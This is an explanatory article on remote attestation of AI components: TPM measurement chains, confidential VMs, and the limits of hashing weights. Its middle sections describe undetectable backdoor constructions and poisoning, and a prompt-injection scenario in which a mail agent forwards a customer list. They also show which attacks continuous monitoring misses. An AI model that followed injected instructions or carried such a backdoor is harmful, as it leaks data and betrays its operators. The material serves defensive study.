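# Remote Attestation and Verification of Learned AI Components

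## What does remote attestation prove?

Remote attestation lets a computer show a distant party which software it is running. The distant party cannot inspect the machine, and a compromised program could send a false report, so attestation relies on hardware. As the machine starts, it records a cryptographic hash of each piece of software before running it. A chip with a signing key that ordinary software cannot read then signs those hashes on request. The distant party checks the signature, compares the hashes with values it already accepts, and decides whether to interact with the machine.

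Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give examples of what depends on that decision in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. A bank's back end might refuse to transact with a system whose state it does not know, and a healthcare system might refuse to send patient records to one. In another use case, a manufacturer wants to hide its machine-learning model from the people who buy its devices, so it releases the decryption key only to a device whose protected environment has passed attestation. Here the model is what is being protected. A harder case is when the system's security depends on the model's outputs, and an older idea from operating-system design helps identify when it does.

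### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a system is the hardware, firmware and software whose failure or misbehavior can break the system's security policy. The term goes back to John Rushby, who used it for the operating system's kernel and the processes that may override its access rules. What belongs to the TCB depends on the policy. A web server is normally outside the operating system's TCB, because an attacker who breaks into it gains only the server's own privileges. But if the policy is that customers of a web shop must not see each other's orders, the web server enforces that policy and is part of the TCB.

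"Trusted" here only means relied on. Every program on a laptop relies on the kernel, so the kernel is trusted even if it has bugs. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system that may or may not justify the choice. Engineers try to make the trusted base trustworthy by keeping it small enough to review line by line or verify mathematically. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, verified a small kernel called seL4 by proving that its C code is functionally correct.

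A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from trained parameters rather than hand-written rules. Like any other component, it belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB) if an error in it could break the policy while every other part worked correctly.

Under FIDO, a standard for logging in to websites, the user's device checks the face or fingerprint and the website accepts the result. If the device uses a neural network for matching, a false match lets a stranger into the account and no later check catches it. In that case, the network's parameters are as much a part of the trusted computing base as the chip that stores the login key.

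Another example is a guardrail, a filter (often itself a learned model) that checks another model's inputs, outputs or tool calls. A company might let a language model read its mail and propose actions such as sending a reply or deleting a file, with a guardrail model approving or blocking each one. If the policy is that customer data must not leave the company, and only the guardrail can stop a proposed message from being sent, the guardrail is in the base. The model that proposes the actions can stay outside the base as long as the guardrail catches every bad proposal. Without the guardrail, that model would be in the base. A model that only suggests captions for holiday photographs is outside the base because its mistakes can't violate the policy.

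### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a rented cloud machine, but only if the machine runs a specific model on a specific software stack. The hospital uses a verifier, a service that evaluates the machine's evidence.

The verifier starts by sending a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted. Without it, the operator could collect good evidence, change the software and then send the old evidence again. Birkholz and colleagues describe two other ways to show that evidence is fresh. One is a signed timestamp, which needs a clock that the verifier can trust, and many protected environments don't have one. The other is an identifier that a distributor sends to both sides at intervals. A nonce needs neither a clock nor a distributor, but it adds a round trip and the verifier has to keep track of the nonces it sends.

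The machine takes its measurements before the nonce arrives. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of code or data, which the machine records when it loads that piece. PCs and servers usually record measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a security chip or its firmware equivalent. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, maintains the TPM specification, and its *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists version 185, of March 2026, as the latest.

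A TPM relies on other components to hash software and send it the values, so all the measurements depend on the code that runs first. Ideally, this code is in read-only memory that nobody can alter. It is called a root of trust, a component that has to behave correctly because nothing else in the machine could detect if it didn't. The boot code hashes the bootloader and then starts it, the bootloader does the same for the kernel, and the kernel can then hash applications and files, including a model's weights. This sequence, in which each component measures the next before handing control to it, is called a chain of trust.

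When the TPM receives the nonce, it signs a statement containing the nonce and the recorded values, using a key that stays inside the TPM. This signed statement, called a quote, is the machine's evidence.

The hospital's verifier now has a valid-looking signature from a key it has never seen. It needs some reason to believe that the key sits in a real security chip and not in a program imitating one. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), a draft for public review, sets out the links for a typical machine:

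1. The vendor of the root of trust signs an endorsement, which states that the root is securely built into the platform and protects its attestation key.
2. The root of trust signs evidence about the firmware that will do further measuring, and about that firmware's key.
3. That firmware signs evidence about the application and the application's key.

The verifier follows these signatures back to a vendor key that it stored beforehand, where the cryptographic evidence ends. According to the same draft, some of the trust always comes from design reviews, factory audits and physical security, which no protocol replaces.

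Finally, the verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are the hashes it accepts. The simplest test is equality. RFC 9334 also allows a policy to accept any member of a set, which helps when several patched versions of a kernel are in use.

A mismatch shows only that something differs from the reference, and a routine firmware update produces one as surely as malware does. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that one bad signal can lead owners of large AI clusters to wrongly condemn hardware worth millions. A match tells the hospital only that the software is the same as the software used to create the reference hash. The article argues that a hash becomes meaningful once someone ties it to an audit, or to a published binary and a public log that the operator cannot secretly rewrite. Without that, the hospital may know nothing about the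 software except that its hash matches.

### How a change to one file reaches the final value

A typical TPM has 24 Platform Configuration Registers. No command writes a chosen value into one of them. Software can only "extend" a register, and the TPM then computes

new = H(old || H(component))

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and the two bars mean that the values stand end to end. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of a widely used open-source firmware project, gives this rule along with a convention for sharing out the registers: register 0 for the manufacturer's firmware, 4 for the boot manager and operating-system loader, 7 for the secure-boot policy, 8 to 15 for the operating system. For the sake of the arithmetic, put everything into one register that starts at r0 = 0:

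r1 = H(r0 || H(firmware))

r2 = H(r1 || H(kernel))

r3 = H(r2 || H(model file))

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example replaces the outer hash with a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the component's digest, and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The digests of the approved firmware, kernel and model file are 12, 30 and 5.

| What the machine loads | r1 | r2 | r3 |
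|---|---|---|---|
| All three components as approved | 12 | 17 | 27 |
| Altered firmware (digest 13) | 13 | 24 | 76 |
| Altered kernel (digest 31) | 12 | 18 | 34 |
| Altered model file (digest 6) | 12 | 17 | 28 |

Any single change gives a different r3, so the verifier, which expects 27, detects it. But an attacker can defeat the toy rule. With the altered kernel, the register holds 18. If the attacker now extends it with a digest of 95, the rule gives 7 × 18 + 95 = 221, whose remainder is 27, and the tampering goes undetected. The whole construction relies on SHA-256 to make this infeasible, because the attacker would have to find an input that hashes to a given 256-bit value, which takes on the order of 2^256 attempts.

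The verifier has to check both the model's digest and the code that computed it, because the digest is only as trustworthy as that code. An altered kernel could load a different model while extending the register with the approved model's digest. The verifier can detect this because the firmware extends the register with the kernel's own digest before the kernel runs. Only a restart clears the register, and the firmware then measures the kernel again.

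A single final value does not show which component changed, so the firmware also keeps an event log of everything that went into the registers. The verifier replays the log and checks whether the result matches the signed value. The log needs no signature of its own because a false entry would change the result.

TianoCore also says that clock readings, fan speeds, boot counts, serial numbers, and anything private must stay out of the registers. The firmware has to hash a program image before relocating it in memory, because the relocated copy differs from one boot to the next. If the registers included such varying details, two identical machines would produce different values, and no publisher could supply a reference value.

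A fixed weights file suits this scheme well, but someone has to decide to measure it. Boot measurement ordinarily covers the path to the operating system, and Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, notes that measuring the model as well is an engineering commitment that not all deployments make. Someone also has to decide to measure the files around the weights. If the server reads its standing instructions to the model from an unmeasured text file, the register holds the same value whatever that file contains.

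### Data that the program supplies

Besides measurements of what the machine loaded, most attestation formats include a field that software can set to any value, and the hardware signs the two together. This field is called the qualifying data in a TPM quote and `report_data` in SGX, an Intel design that isolates a single program. The field is short, so programs normally put a hash in it.

One use is to tie an output to the state of the machine. Sokolov starts from a signed log in which an AI agent's own software records what the agent did, and objects that with such a log "the witness is also the suspect". His remedy is to put the hash of the logged outcome, together with the verifier's nonce, into the qualifying data of a quote, while one register carries a digest that stands for the model. He then tried four cases:

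- With the expected state and a fresh nonce, the verifier accepted the quote.
- With a different model digest in the register, the signature was still valid but the comparison with the reference failed.
- With an old quote in reply to a new nonce, the freshness check failed.
- With a forged outcome attached to a genuine quote, the check on the qualifying data failed.

The experiment ran on an emulated TPM on one workstation, with a synthetic log entry and a made-up digest instead of one computed from a model file. It shows that the protocol can distinguish these cases, but as Sokolov says, it shows nothing about real hardware.

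The other common use is to tie the evidence to a communication channel. Suppose a dishonest machine receives the hospital's nonce, passes it to an honest machine elsewhere, and returns the honest machine's evidence. The signature is genuine, the nonce is fresh and the hashes match, so the hospital sends the patient records to the dishonest machine. To prevent this, Birkholz and colleagues require a secure association between evidence and the environment it describes. The program on the honest machine can create this association by generating a key pair, keeping the private key to itself, and putting the hash of the public key in the field. The hospital then encrypts the records to that public key, so the dishonest machine can forward them but not read them.

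The hardware signs the supplied value without checking whether it is true. In SGX, the isolated program supplies the value and the processor adds that program's measurement, so the verifier knows which code chose the value. With a TPM, any software allowed to use the attestation key can choose the value, and the verifier has to rely on the measured operating system to keep other programs from using the key.

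### Who does what

RFC 9334 gives names to the parties, and much of the later literature uses them. Applied to the hospital they look like this:

| Role | Task | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The cloud machine |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result | A service that the hospital or a third party runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The server that holds the records |
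| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the acceptable hashes | The publishers of the firmware, kernel and model |

Two other roles write policy, one for the verifier and one for the relying party. One organisation may hold several roles. A small hospital might run the verifier and the records server on the same computer, and a chip maker often supplies both endorsements and reference values.

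A relying party can get the verifier's result in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the cloud machine sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result back and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the machine gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. Because the signed result in the passport model can be reused, the relying party has to consider how old it is. The background-check model may expose details of the machine's software to every relying party, which would help an attacker looking for an outdated version.

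Whichever route the result takes, some decision has to depend on it. The Trusted Computing Group article points out that a verifier has no effect on security if it only files its results where nobody looks. In our example, the records server must withhold the records when attestation fails.

### Confidential virtual machines and accelerators

TPM evidence typically describes a whole machine, which puts the firmware and host operating system in the TCB. This is awkward for the hospital because the cloud operator controls most of that software. A trusted execution environment (TEE) narrows the TCB. The hardware isolates the TEE so that the host operating system can neither read nor change its contents, and the TEE can produce evidence about its own state.

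A confidential virtual machine is a TEE large enough to hold a complete operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA among the prominent TEE designs. The hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory, hashes its initial code and configuration, and signs a report containing that hash, called the measurement, and the verifier's nonce. Bicakci reduces the verifier's work to checking that the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificate chain, the measurement matches a trusted reference, and the nonce is fresh. The TCB no longer includes the host operating system, but it still includes the processor and everything inside the virtual machine on which the policy depends.

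The hash of the initial contents may not include the model, because weights are large and servers commonly load them from disk or over the network after the virtual machine has started. For attestation to cover the weights, the measured code must hash the weight file and either reject the file if its hash differs from one built into the code's image or add the hash to the evidence.

Large models also do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs) or other accelerators, outside the processor that protects the virtual machine, so the accelerator needs its own identity and evidence. Trusted Computing Group describes newer accelerators that support SPDM, a protocol that lets a device authenticate itself, report measurements and set up an encrypted connection. That connection ends inside the confidential virtual machine, and the host carries only ciphertext between the virtual machine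 and the accelerator. TianoCore describes a similar arrangement for ordinary boot, in which the platform firmware asks an SPDM device for measurements of its firmware and configuration and extends registers 2 and 3 with them. These measurements identify the device's firmware and settings, but the verifier still depends on the software that loaded the weights into the accelerator's memory to identify them.

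### What the verifier may conclude

If every check passes, the hospital's verifier can conclude that a device of a stated make and type, in the configuration that the evidence describes, loaded code and data with these hashes after its last reset and before the evidence was signed. It can also conclude that the evidence was signed after the verifier sent its nonce. If the evidence includes supplied data, the verifier can conclude that software with access to the signing facility chose that data.

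The conclusion holds only if the signing key has not leaked, the hardware isolates what it should, and the first measuring code worked correctly. It also covers only what the machine loaded, not later changes to software already running. A nonce shows that the signature is recent but not when the measurements were taken, and Birkholz and colleagues note that the machine may have generated the values long before it signed them. If a server boots with approved software in March and an intruder takes over the running kernel in June without loading anything that the machine measures, a quote from July will still contain the March values, with a new signature.

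Knowing which model is running also does not establish how it will behave. Bicakci proposes a way for outsiders to check which model and scoring rubric a funding agency used on a grant application, but states that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision". Similarly, the hospital can establish that the cloud machine loaded the weights file it asked for, inside a confidential virtual machine on a genuine processor, and can send the records on that basis, but attestation does not show whether the model's output will be good.

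## Why does measuring a learned policy not show how it behaves?

For ordinary software, a matching hash can be good evidence about behaviour if someone has read the source code behind it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that depends on this. Many AI agents reach language models through a router, a service that picks a provider, forwards the request and handles the billing. An ordinary router can read and alter everything it carries, including the commands a model sends back for the agent to run. The system runs the router's message-handling code in a TEE, and a small program on the user's side holds each message back until attestation succeeds.

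The user wants to know that the router delivers every message unchanged and only to approved providers. Xie and colleagues get there in four steps, which they call Audit, Reproduce, Pin, Attest:

1. The user, or a coding agent working for the user, reads the source code and checks that it follows these rules.
2. The user builds the program from that source and notes its hash. The build is reproducible, which means that the same source always gives the same bytes.
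3. The user's program stores this hash as the one it will accept.
4. The router's hardware signs evidence that the TEE loaded a program with this hash.

Xie and colleagues write that attestation, the last step, "proves code identity, not benignity", so the conclusion about behaviour has to come from the audit. An audit is practical here because the trusted code that carries the messages is only 851 lines long.

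### The step that fails for a model

A learned policy is the mapping from inputs to outputs or actions that a model acquires in training. The model's weights produce this policy, and attestation provides a hash that identifies the weights. The hash doesn't show whether the policy has a property that the relying party cares about, such as never sending customer data outside the company.

A reviewer can check the router's property by reading its code, but a weights file has nothing comparable to read. Training adjusts billions of numbers together until the model does well on its examples, and nobody writes down what any one number is for. No line in the file corresponds to "check the recipient's address", so a reviewer can't read the file to see whether that check is right.

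The reviewer could also re-run the training from its code and data. Getting the same hash would show where the weights came from, much as a reproducible build does for a program. But P also covers inputs that are not in the training data. To learn about P(f_w), someone has to go beyond checking the hash and either run the model on test inputs or prove a theorem about the weights.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

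*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for certain networks, no efficient tool can find one particular kind of flaw, as long as some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. This limit would remain even if better tools might one day let reviewers read weights. The paper considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company wants to get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, and to sell this as a service. A hidden mechanism of this kind is a backdoor, and the secret that activates it is the backdoor key.

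Their definition compares an honest training procedure, which outputs a classifier, with a dishonest one, which outputs a classifier and a key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a nearby input x' that the classifier puts in the opposite class. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two procedures' classifiers apart noticeably better than by guessing. In the black-box version of this definition, the algorithm can only send inputs to the classifier and see the outputs. In the white-box version, it has the classifier's complete description, including the weights, as does a verifier that holds the weights file.

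Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box construction works for any classifier. The trainer adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature on it. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's answer. Only the holder of the signing key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof requires only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. But the construction does not hide the signature checker from someone who examines the network's weights.

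The white-box result covers a narrower class of networks. One of them computes

h(x) = sign( Σ a_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) )

Here the trainer draws each vector g_i and each offset b_i at random and trains only the output weights a_i. A dishonest trainer draws the g_i from a distribution chosen so that adding the key to x shifts every ⟨g_i, x⟩ by about one half plus a whole number. Since cos(2π(t + 1/2)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign, which flips the classifier's decision. Distinguishing these vectors from honest ones would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is as hard as the lattice problems that post-quantum cryptography relies on. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, relies instead on the assumed hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

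Even with the weights, the training data and a matching hash, the bank in this example could still be unable to tell whether its classifier has a backdoor. Checking the training run would not be enough either, because the dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank would also have to supply those numbers itself or get proof that the trainer drew them fairly.

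These white-box proofs apply to classifiers with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay random. Engineers usually train all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive that. In the construction based on lattice problems, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs that outperform the ones the key provides, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The hidden backdoor therefore gives its owner no extra power.

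Bogdanov and colleagues extend undetectable backdoors to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink distances by more than a bounded factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The backdoor is a secret vector z. Adding z to any input produces a different input with almost the same output, and no efficient algorithm without z can find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network's output for an altered image of a boot was much closer to its output for the original image than to its output for another boot. A face matcher, which treats close outputs as a match, could accept the wrong person this way. If the first layer compresses n input values to m, the backdoored and honest networks differ statistically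 by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100 values, this bound is about 0.1, and it limits even a detector with unlimited computing power. Commercial language models train their first layer, so the theorem does not cover them.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on attackers who influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Each trigger follows a secret rule, and the attack succeeds if the model learns the rule from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

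Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the models applied this rule to new lists with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defender reconstructed it with an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.93. The other rule depended on the remainder after multiplying all 16 numbers by secret factors, adding the products and dividing by 1,024. On that rule, the accuracy of both attacker and defender stayed near 0.5, the level of guessing.

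This helps a company that trains its own model on outside data, once an incident or a red-team exercise has produced enough examples of the trigger. An untrusted vendor can edit the weights directly or choose the random numbers, so it does not help a company that gets its weights from one.

A company can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022 adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the classifier's answers, which works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some learning tasks a defender can remove or weaken backdoors with only query access to the model. Whether this is possible depends on properties of the true labels, which the attacker does not control. The defence is ordinary code around the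 model, so a verifier can measure it, but someone still has to show that the task has the required properties.

### Same weights, different input

Even without a backdoor, a model's behaviour depends on what it reads. A language model can follow instructions hidden in the data it processes, which is called prompt injection. Suppose an agent reads a company's mail and can send replies. It summarises the mail correctly in the morning, but in the afternoon it follows a message telling it to forward the customer list to an outside address. The weights have not changed, so a quote taken after the leak contains the same H(w) as one taken before it.

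Bicakci addresses this problem for grant applications, where an applicant might hide a request for the maximum score in white text or in a PDF's metadata. The proposed system strips content that a human reader would not see, hashes both the original and cleaned documents, and records anything that looks like an instruction. This stops some attacks, but an instruction in ordinary visible text can get through. If the model follows it, the score will be wrong even though every hash matches and the attested record correctly shows that the approved model applied the approved rubric to the submitted document.

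The attested router has a similar limit. Xie and colleagues guarantee that it delivers the model's reply unchanged, but they explicitly assume that the model is honest. If the model produces a harmful command, the router still delivers it to the agent.

### State outside the measurement

An agent's behaviour also depends on more than its weights. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identity of a model from that of an agent. A hash of the weights can identify the model, and it stays the same until someone retrains the model. The agent also includes a system prompt (its standing instructions), the tools it may use and the credentials it holds, all of which can change from one session to the next. An attacker can alter the prompt, steal a credential or misuse a tool without changing the model.

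A measurement can also easily miss other state that affects behaviour. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a server adds to a base model to specialise it. If the evidence covers only the base model, the server can switch adapters and change the function the model computes without changing the hash. Many agents also search a document collection before they answer, and some keep notes from earlier sessions. A false entry in either can affect answers long after it was written.

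The operator can measure much of this. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies, specify evidence for several parts of an AI system:

- **Weights:** a file can exceed 100 gigabytes, and hashing it at start-up would take too long. The operator stores it under authenticated encryption, so that decryption fails if anyone has changed the file, and records the resulting digest.
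- **Guardrail settings:** the system hashes the system prompt, the filter rules and the safety policies as it loads them.
- **Retrieved documents:** a signed list names the document collections and databases that the model may use, and the system flags connections to any others.

The list of sources can include a hash of a fixed document collection but only the address of a live database, so it doesn't show what someone added to the database this morning. Spina and colleagues also warn that AI systems often run Python and similar languages, which can fetch and execute code while the program is running, and that the measuring software may miss this code.

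Otsuka and colleagues note that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input, because models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw. Sokolov explains that to reproduce an answer exactly, a third party would need the sampling settings, the state of the random number generator, and the same numerical software and hardware. The hardware matters because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order, and floating-point rounding makes the sum depend on the order.

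Measuring all of this would show the verifier exactly which configuration ran. The verifier would still have to predict how the model responds to that prompt and those documents, which it cannot determine from their hashes or from the hash of the weights.

### Changing weights and changing hashes

Some models keep learning while they are in use. Each update gives the weights a new hash, and nobody can publish a reference value in advance because the new weights depend on data that do not exist yet. The new hash also doesn't show how much the model has changed, since changing one weight and retraining the whole model both produce a value with no visible relation to the old one.

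An operator can avoid the problem by freezing the weights between reviewed releases. Alternatively, the operator can measure the initial weights and the code that updates them, but the verifier then knows only how the weights are updated, not their current values. Spina and colleagues provide a place in the evidence for reports from tools that monitor a model's outputs for drift, and leave the format of those reports to a future version.

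The opposite problem arises when a change to the file is harmless. Operators often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it needs less memory and runs faster. For example, a toy model might flag a payment when 0.52a − 0.27b is greater than zero, where a and b are two facts about the payment. Rounding the weights to one decimal place gives 0.5a − 0.3b.

| Payment | Original score | Rounded score | Same decision? |
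|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Yes, both flag it |
| a = 1, b = 3 | −0.29 | −0.40 | Yes, neither flags it |
| a = 1, b = 1.8 | 0.034 | −0.04 | No, only the original flags it |

The rounded file has a different hash, so a verifier that checks for equality will reject it. For positive a, the two versions disagree only when b/a lies between about 1.67 and 1.93. The rejection is a false alarm if such payments never occur and justified if fraudsters can arrange them, but the hash doesn't show which is the case. Anyone can work out where the decisions differ when there are only two weights, but with billions, the operator has to test the new version and then get its hash added to the accepted set.

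### Start-up evidence and repeated evidence

In practice, attestation evidence is often old. In a post about its confidential computing products, NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, which adds no delay to individual requests afterwards. A one-time check is convenient for a busy server, but it misses later changes, such as the intruder taking over the running kernel in the earlier example.

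Spina and colleagues propose repeating the checks for as long as the workload runs. They divide the evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers the processor, the firmware and any GPU. The image layer covers the software and model files that the machine loaded. The runtime layer covers what has happened since then, and is checked every 60 seconds by default.

In the runtime layer, software inside the TEE hashes important kernel tables and compares them with their start-up values. It also lists the loaded kernel modules, the programs that have started, the outbound network connections and each program's pattern of calls to the operating system. An appraiser in or next to the TEE compares this evidence with the approved values and issues a verdict of pass, alert or fail. Only the signed verdict leaves the machine, because the raw evidence may run to gigabytes and would reveal private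 details. After a failure, the relying party withdraws its trust, for instance by cutting off access to decryption keys. The system also treats it as a failure if the machine sends nothing for twice the interval, 120 seconds by default.

Repeated checks close part of the time gap, as the mail-reading agent shows:

| Event after start-up | Would start-up evidence reveal it? | Would the repeated checks reveal it? |
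|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters the kernel's table of system calls | No | Yes, at the next check |
| The agent connects to a server outside the approved list | No | Yes |
| An injected instruction makes the agent send the customer list through the company's own mail server | No | No |
| Someone sends an input that activates a backdoor in the weights | No | No |

In the last two cases, nothing the checks examine has changed. The same program sends data over a permitted connection, and the weights and the kernel match their reference values. Checking more often doesn't help, because each round provides fresh evidence of the same state.

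Spina and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their runtime layer monitors programs and connections but not the content that passes through them, and an attacker who stays within the expected pattern will not trigger it. They also place prompt injection and poisoned training data outside the scope of infrastructure attestation. Some versions of the checks can miss even changes to the kernel, because an attacker with enough privileges can attach code to kernel functions without altering the tables that the software hashes. The draft requires operators whose tools do not check for such code to disclose that.

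### Audited programs have bugs too

A critic could object that ordinary software has the same gap between identity and behaviour. Audited programs contain bugs, receive hostile inputs and read unmeasured configuration files. Recompiling a program can change its hash without changing what it does. Reviewers also make mistakes. Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of the router's rules and asked two commercial coding agents to find them. One found all ten and the other found eight, even though the trusted code is short.

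Much of this difference is one of degree. Unmeasured settings and old evidence cause the same problems for a web server as for a model, and have the same remedies. If nobody has reviewed a program of ten million lines, the relying party learns little more from its hash than from the hash of a neural network. Some learned components are also easy to review. Anyone can read the two-weight payment model above and work out exactly which payments it flags.

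Verifying a large model differs in kind from verifying ordinary code when a property must hold for every input. The operator of the attested router cannot redirect a message to an unapproved address, because the measured code contains a fixed list of destinations and the operator's control channel has no field that could carry another one. A reviewer can confirm this by reading a small part of the program, and the conclusion holds for every message because the router copies messages without interpreting them. A large model has no small part that a reviewer could check for such a property while ignoring the rest.

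In a SQL injection attack, text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, and a reviewer can check that they did. A language model, however, receives its instructions and data as one sequence of text, and no known training method makes it reliably keep them apart.

A reviewer can reject a program that contains a block of unreadable code, since an honest programmer could have written it more clearly. Under the same rule, the reviewer would have to reject every large neural network, because honest training also produces weights that nobody can read. A more careful reviewer might catch a bug that a source code audit missed, but would not be able to detect the backdoors in the white-box constructions that Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2022. No efficient test can tell those backdoored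 networks from honest ones unless the cryptographic assumptions are false.

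## Can test results be tied to a measured model?

A relying party that can't work out a model's behaviour from its hash can still ask for the model's test results, which hardware can sign. This kind of evidence derives from two 2004 proposals that tried to attest what software does as well as which software it is.

### Properties instead of binaries

In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) objected that attestation certifies an executable, while the remote party wants to know whether the program obeys a security policy. They also objected that users install patches in any combination, which creates too many versions for a verifier to keep an approved hash for each. A program with 20 independent patches has about a million possible versions (2^20).

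They proposed putting a trusted language virtual machine, like the one that runs Java programs, between the program and the verifier. The remote party names a property, and the virtual machine checks the program for it or enforces it while the program runs. For example, the property might be that the program uses a restricted interface that cannot open arbitrary network connections. The virtual machine can check this because Java's compiled code keeps the program's types and class structure. The verifier still has to check the hashes of the virtual machine and everything beneath it, and trust the virtual machine to analyse programs correctly.

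In the same year, Sadeghi and Stüble's *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* relied on an outside authority instead. The authority works out which configurations have a property, and the verifier accepts any machine with one of those configurations, trusting that the authority judged them all correctly. Bechtold's *Property-based Remote Attestation* (2005) describes the mechanisms as translating required properties into concrete platform configurations and back, so that a machine need not reveal its exact software to the other side.

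Neither proposal solves the problem for a neural network. A weights file has no types or classes for a virtual machine to analyse, and an authority would need some way to find out what the model does before vouching for it. But one of Haldar and colleagues' examples carries over, because it relies on testing, which doesn't require understanding the internals of what is tested. Before a distributed computing project sends work to a volunteer's computer, it could have the virtual machine run a suite of floating-point programs and attest the results.

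### A test inside a protected environment

Suppose a company wants to buy a guardrail model that blocks outgoing messages containing customer data. The vendor won't hand over the weights, and the company won't take the vendor's word for a score. They agree on 1,000 test messages and on a scoring program, and then proceed as follows:

1. The vendor's machine starts a TEE from an image that contains the scoring program. The hardware measures the image.
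2. Software in the TEE reads in the model and the test messages, and hashes them.
3. The scoring program runs the model on every message, compares its decisions with the correct ones and computes the score.
4. The software puts a hash of the model's hash, the test set's hash, the score and the company's challenge into the field for supplied data.
5. The hardware signs this field together with the measurement of the image.

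The company's verifier checks the signature and compares each hash with its expected value. If the evidence left out the model's hash, the vendor could test a better model than the one it sells. Without the test set's hash, the vendor could use easier messages, and without the measurement of the image, it could run a program that prints any score the vendor chooses. When the guardrail later goes into service, ordinary attestation shows whether the machine loaded the tested weights.

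In step 2, the vendor, who controls the disk, could give the TEE one file to hash and another to use, so the software has to hash the same bytes it uses. This is easy if the whole test set fits in protected memory. But a large dataset usually stays on disk, and the program fetches records as it needs them, often in random order. An ordinary hash of the records in the order they are read would then differ each time.

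In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) solve this with a multiset hash, which gives the same value whatever order the records are read in. The software turns each record, joined to its index, into a number and multiplies the numbers together modulo a large prime. For example, if the prime is 101 and three records become 5, 7 and 11, their product is 385, which leaves a remainder of 82 in any order. If the host swaps the contents of records 1 and 2, each is joined to the wrong index, so both numbers change and the product almost certainly does too. The real scheme uses a 2,048-bit prime, and its security depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once, as a benchmark normally does.

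### Three systems that do this

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest of the three systems described here and was built for classifiers in Intel SGX. It defines signed evidence for accuracy, fairness and robustness. Its example fairness score is the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a particular decision. For robustness, the TEE generates slightly altered inputs designed to fool the model, then measures accuracy on them.

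The timing tests for the accuracy evidence covered six models that predict income from census data, age group from faces, or sentiment from film reviews. The largest had 14.7 million parameters. Hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the running time, or 34 milliseconds on a 9.7-second job, and most of that was for the signature. The baseline was the same job already running in SGX, so these figures exclude the overhead of SGX itself.

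The verifier in Laminator trusts Intel's signing keys, whoever certified the test set as suitable, and whoever decides which measurement belongs to a program that really computes accuracy. In the prototype, these measurements are a fixed list inside the verifier. Duddu and colleagues write that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness". Their example is training with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model reveals about any one person in its data. Evidence that the training program ran does not show that it implements the technique correctly.

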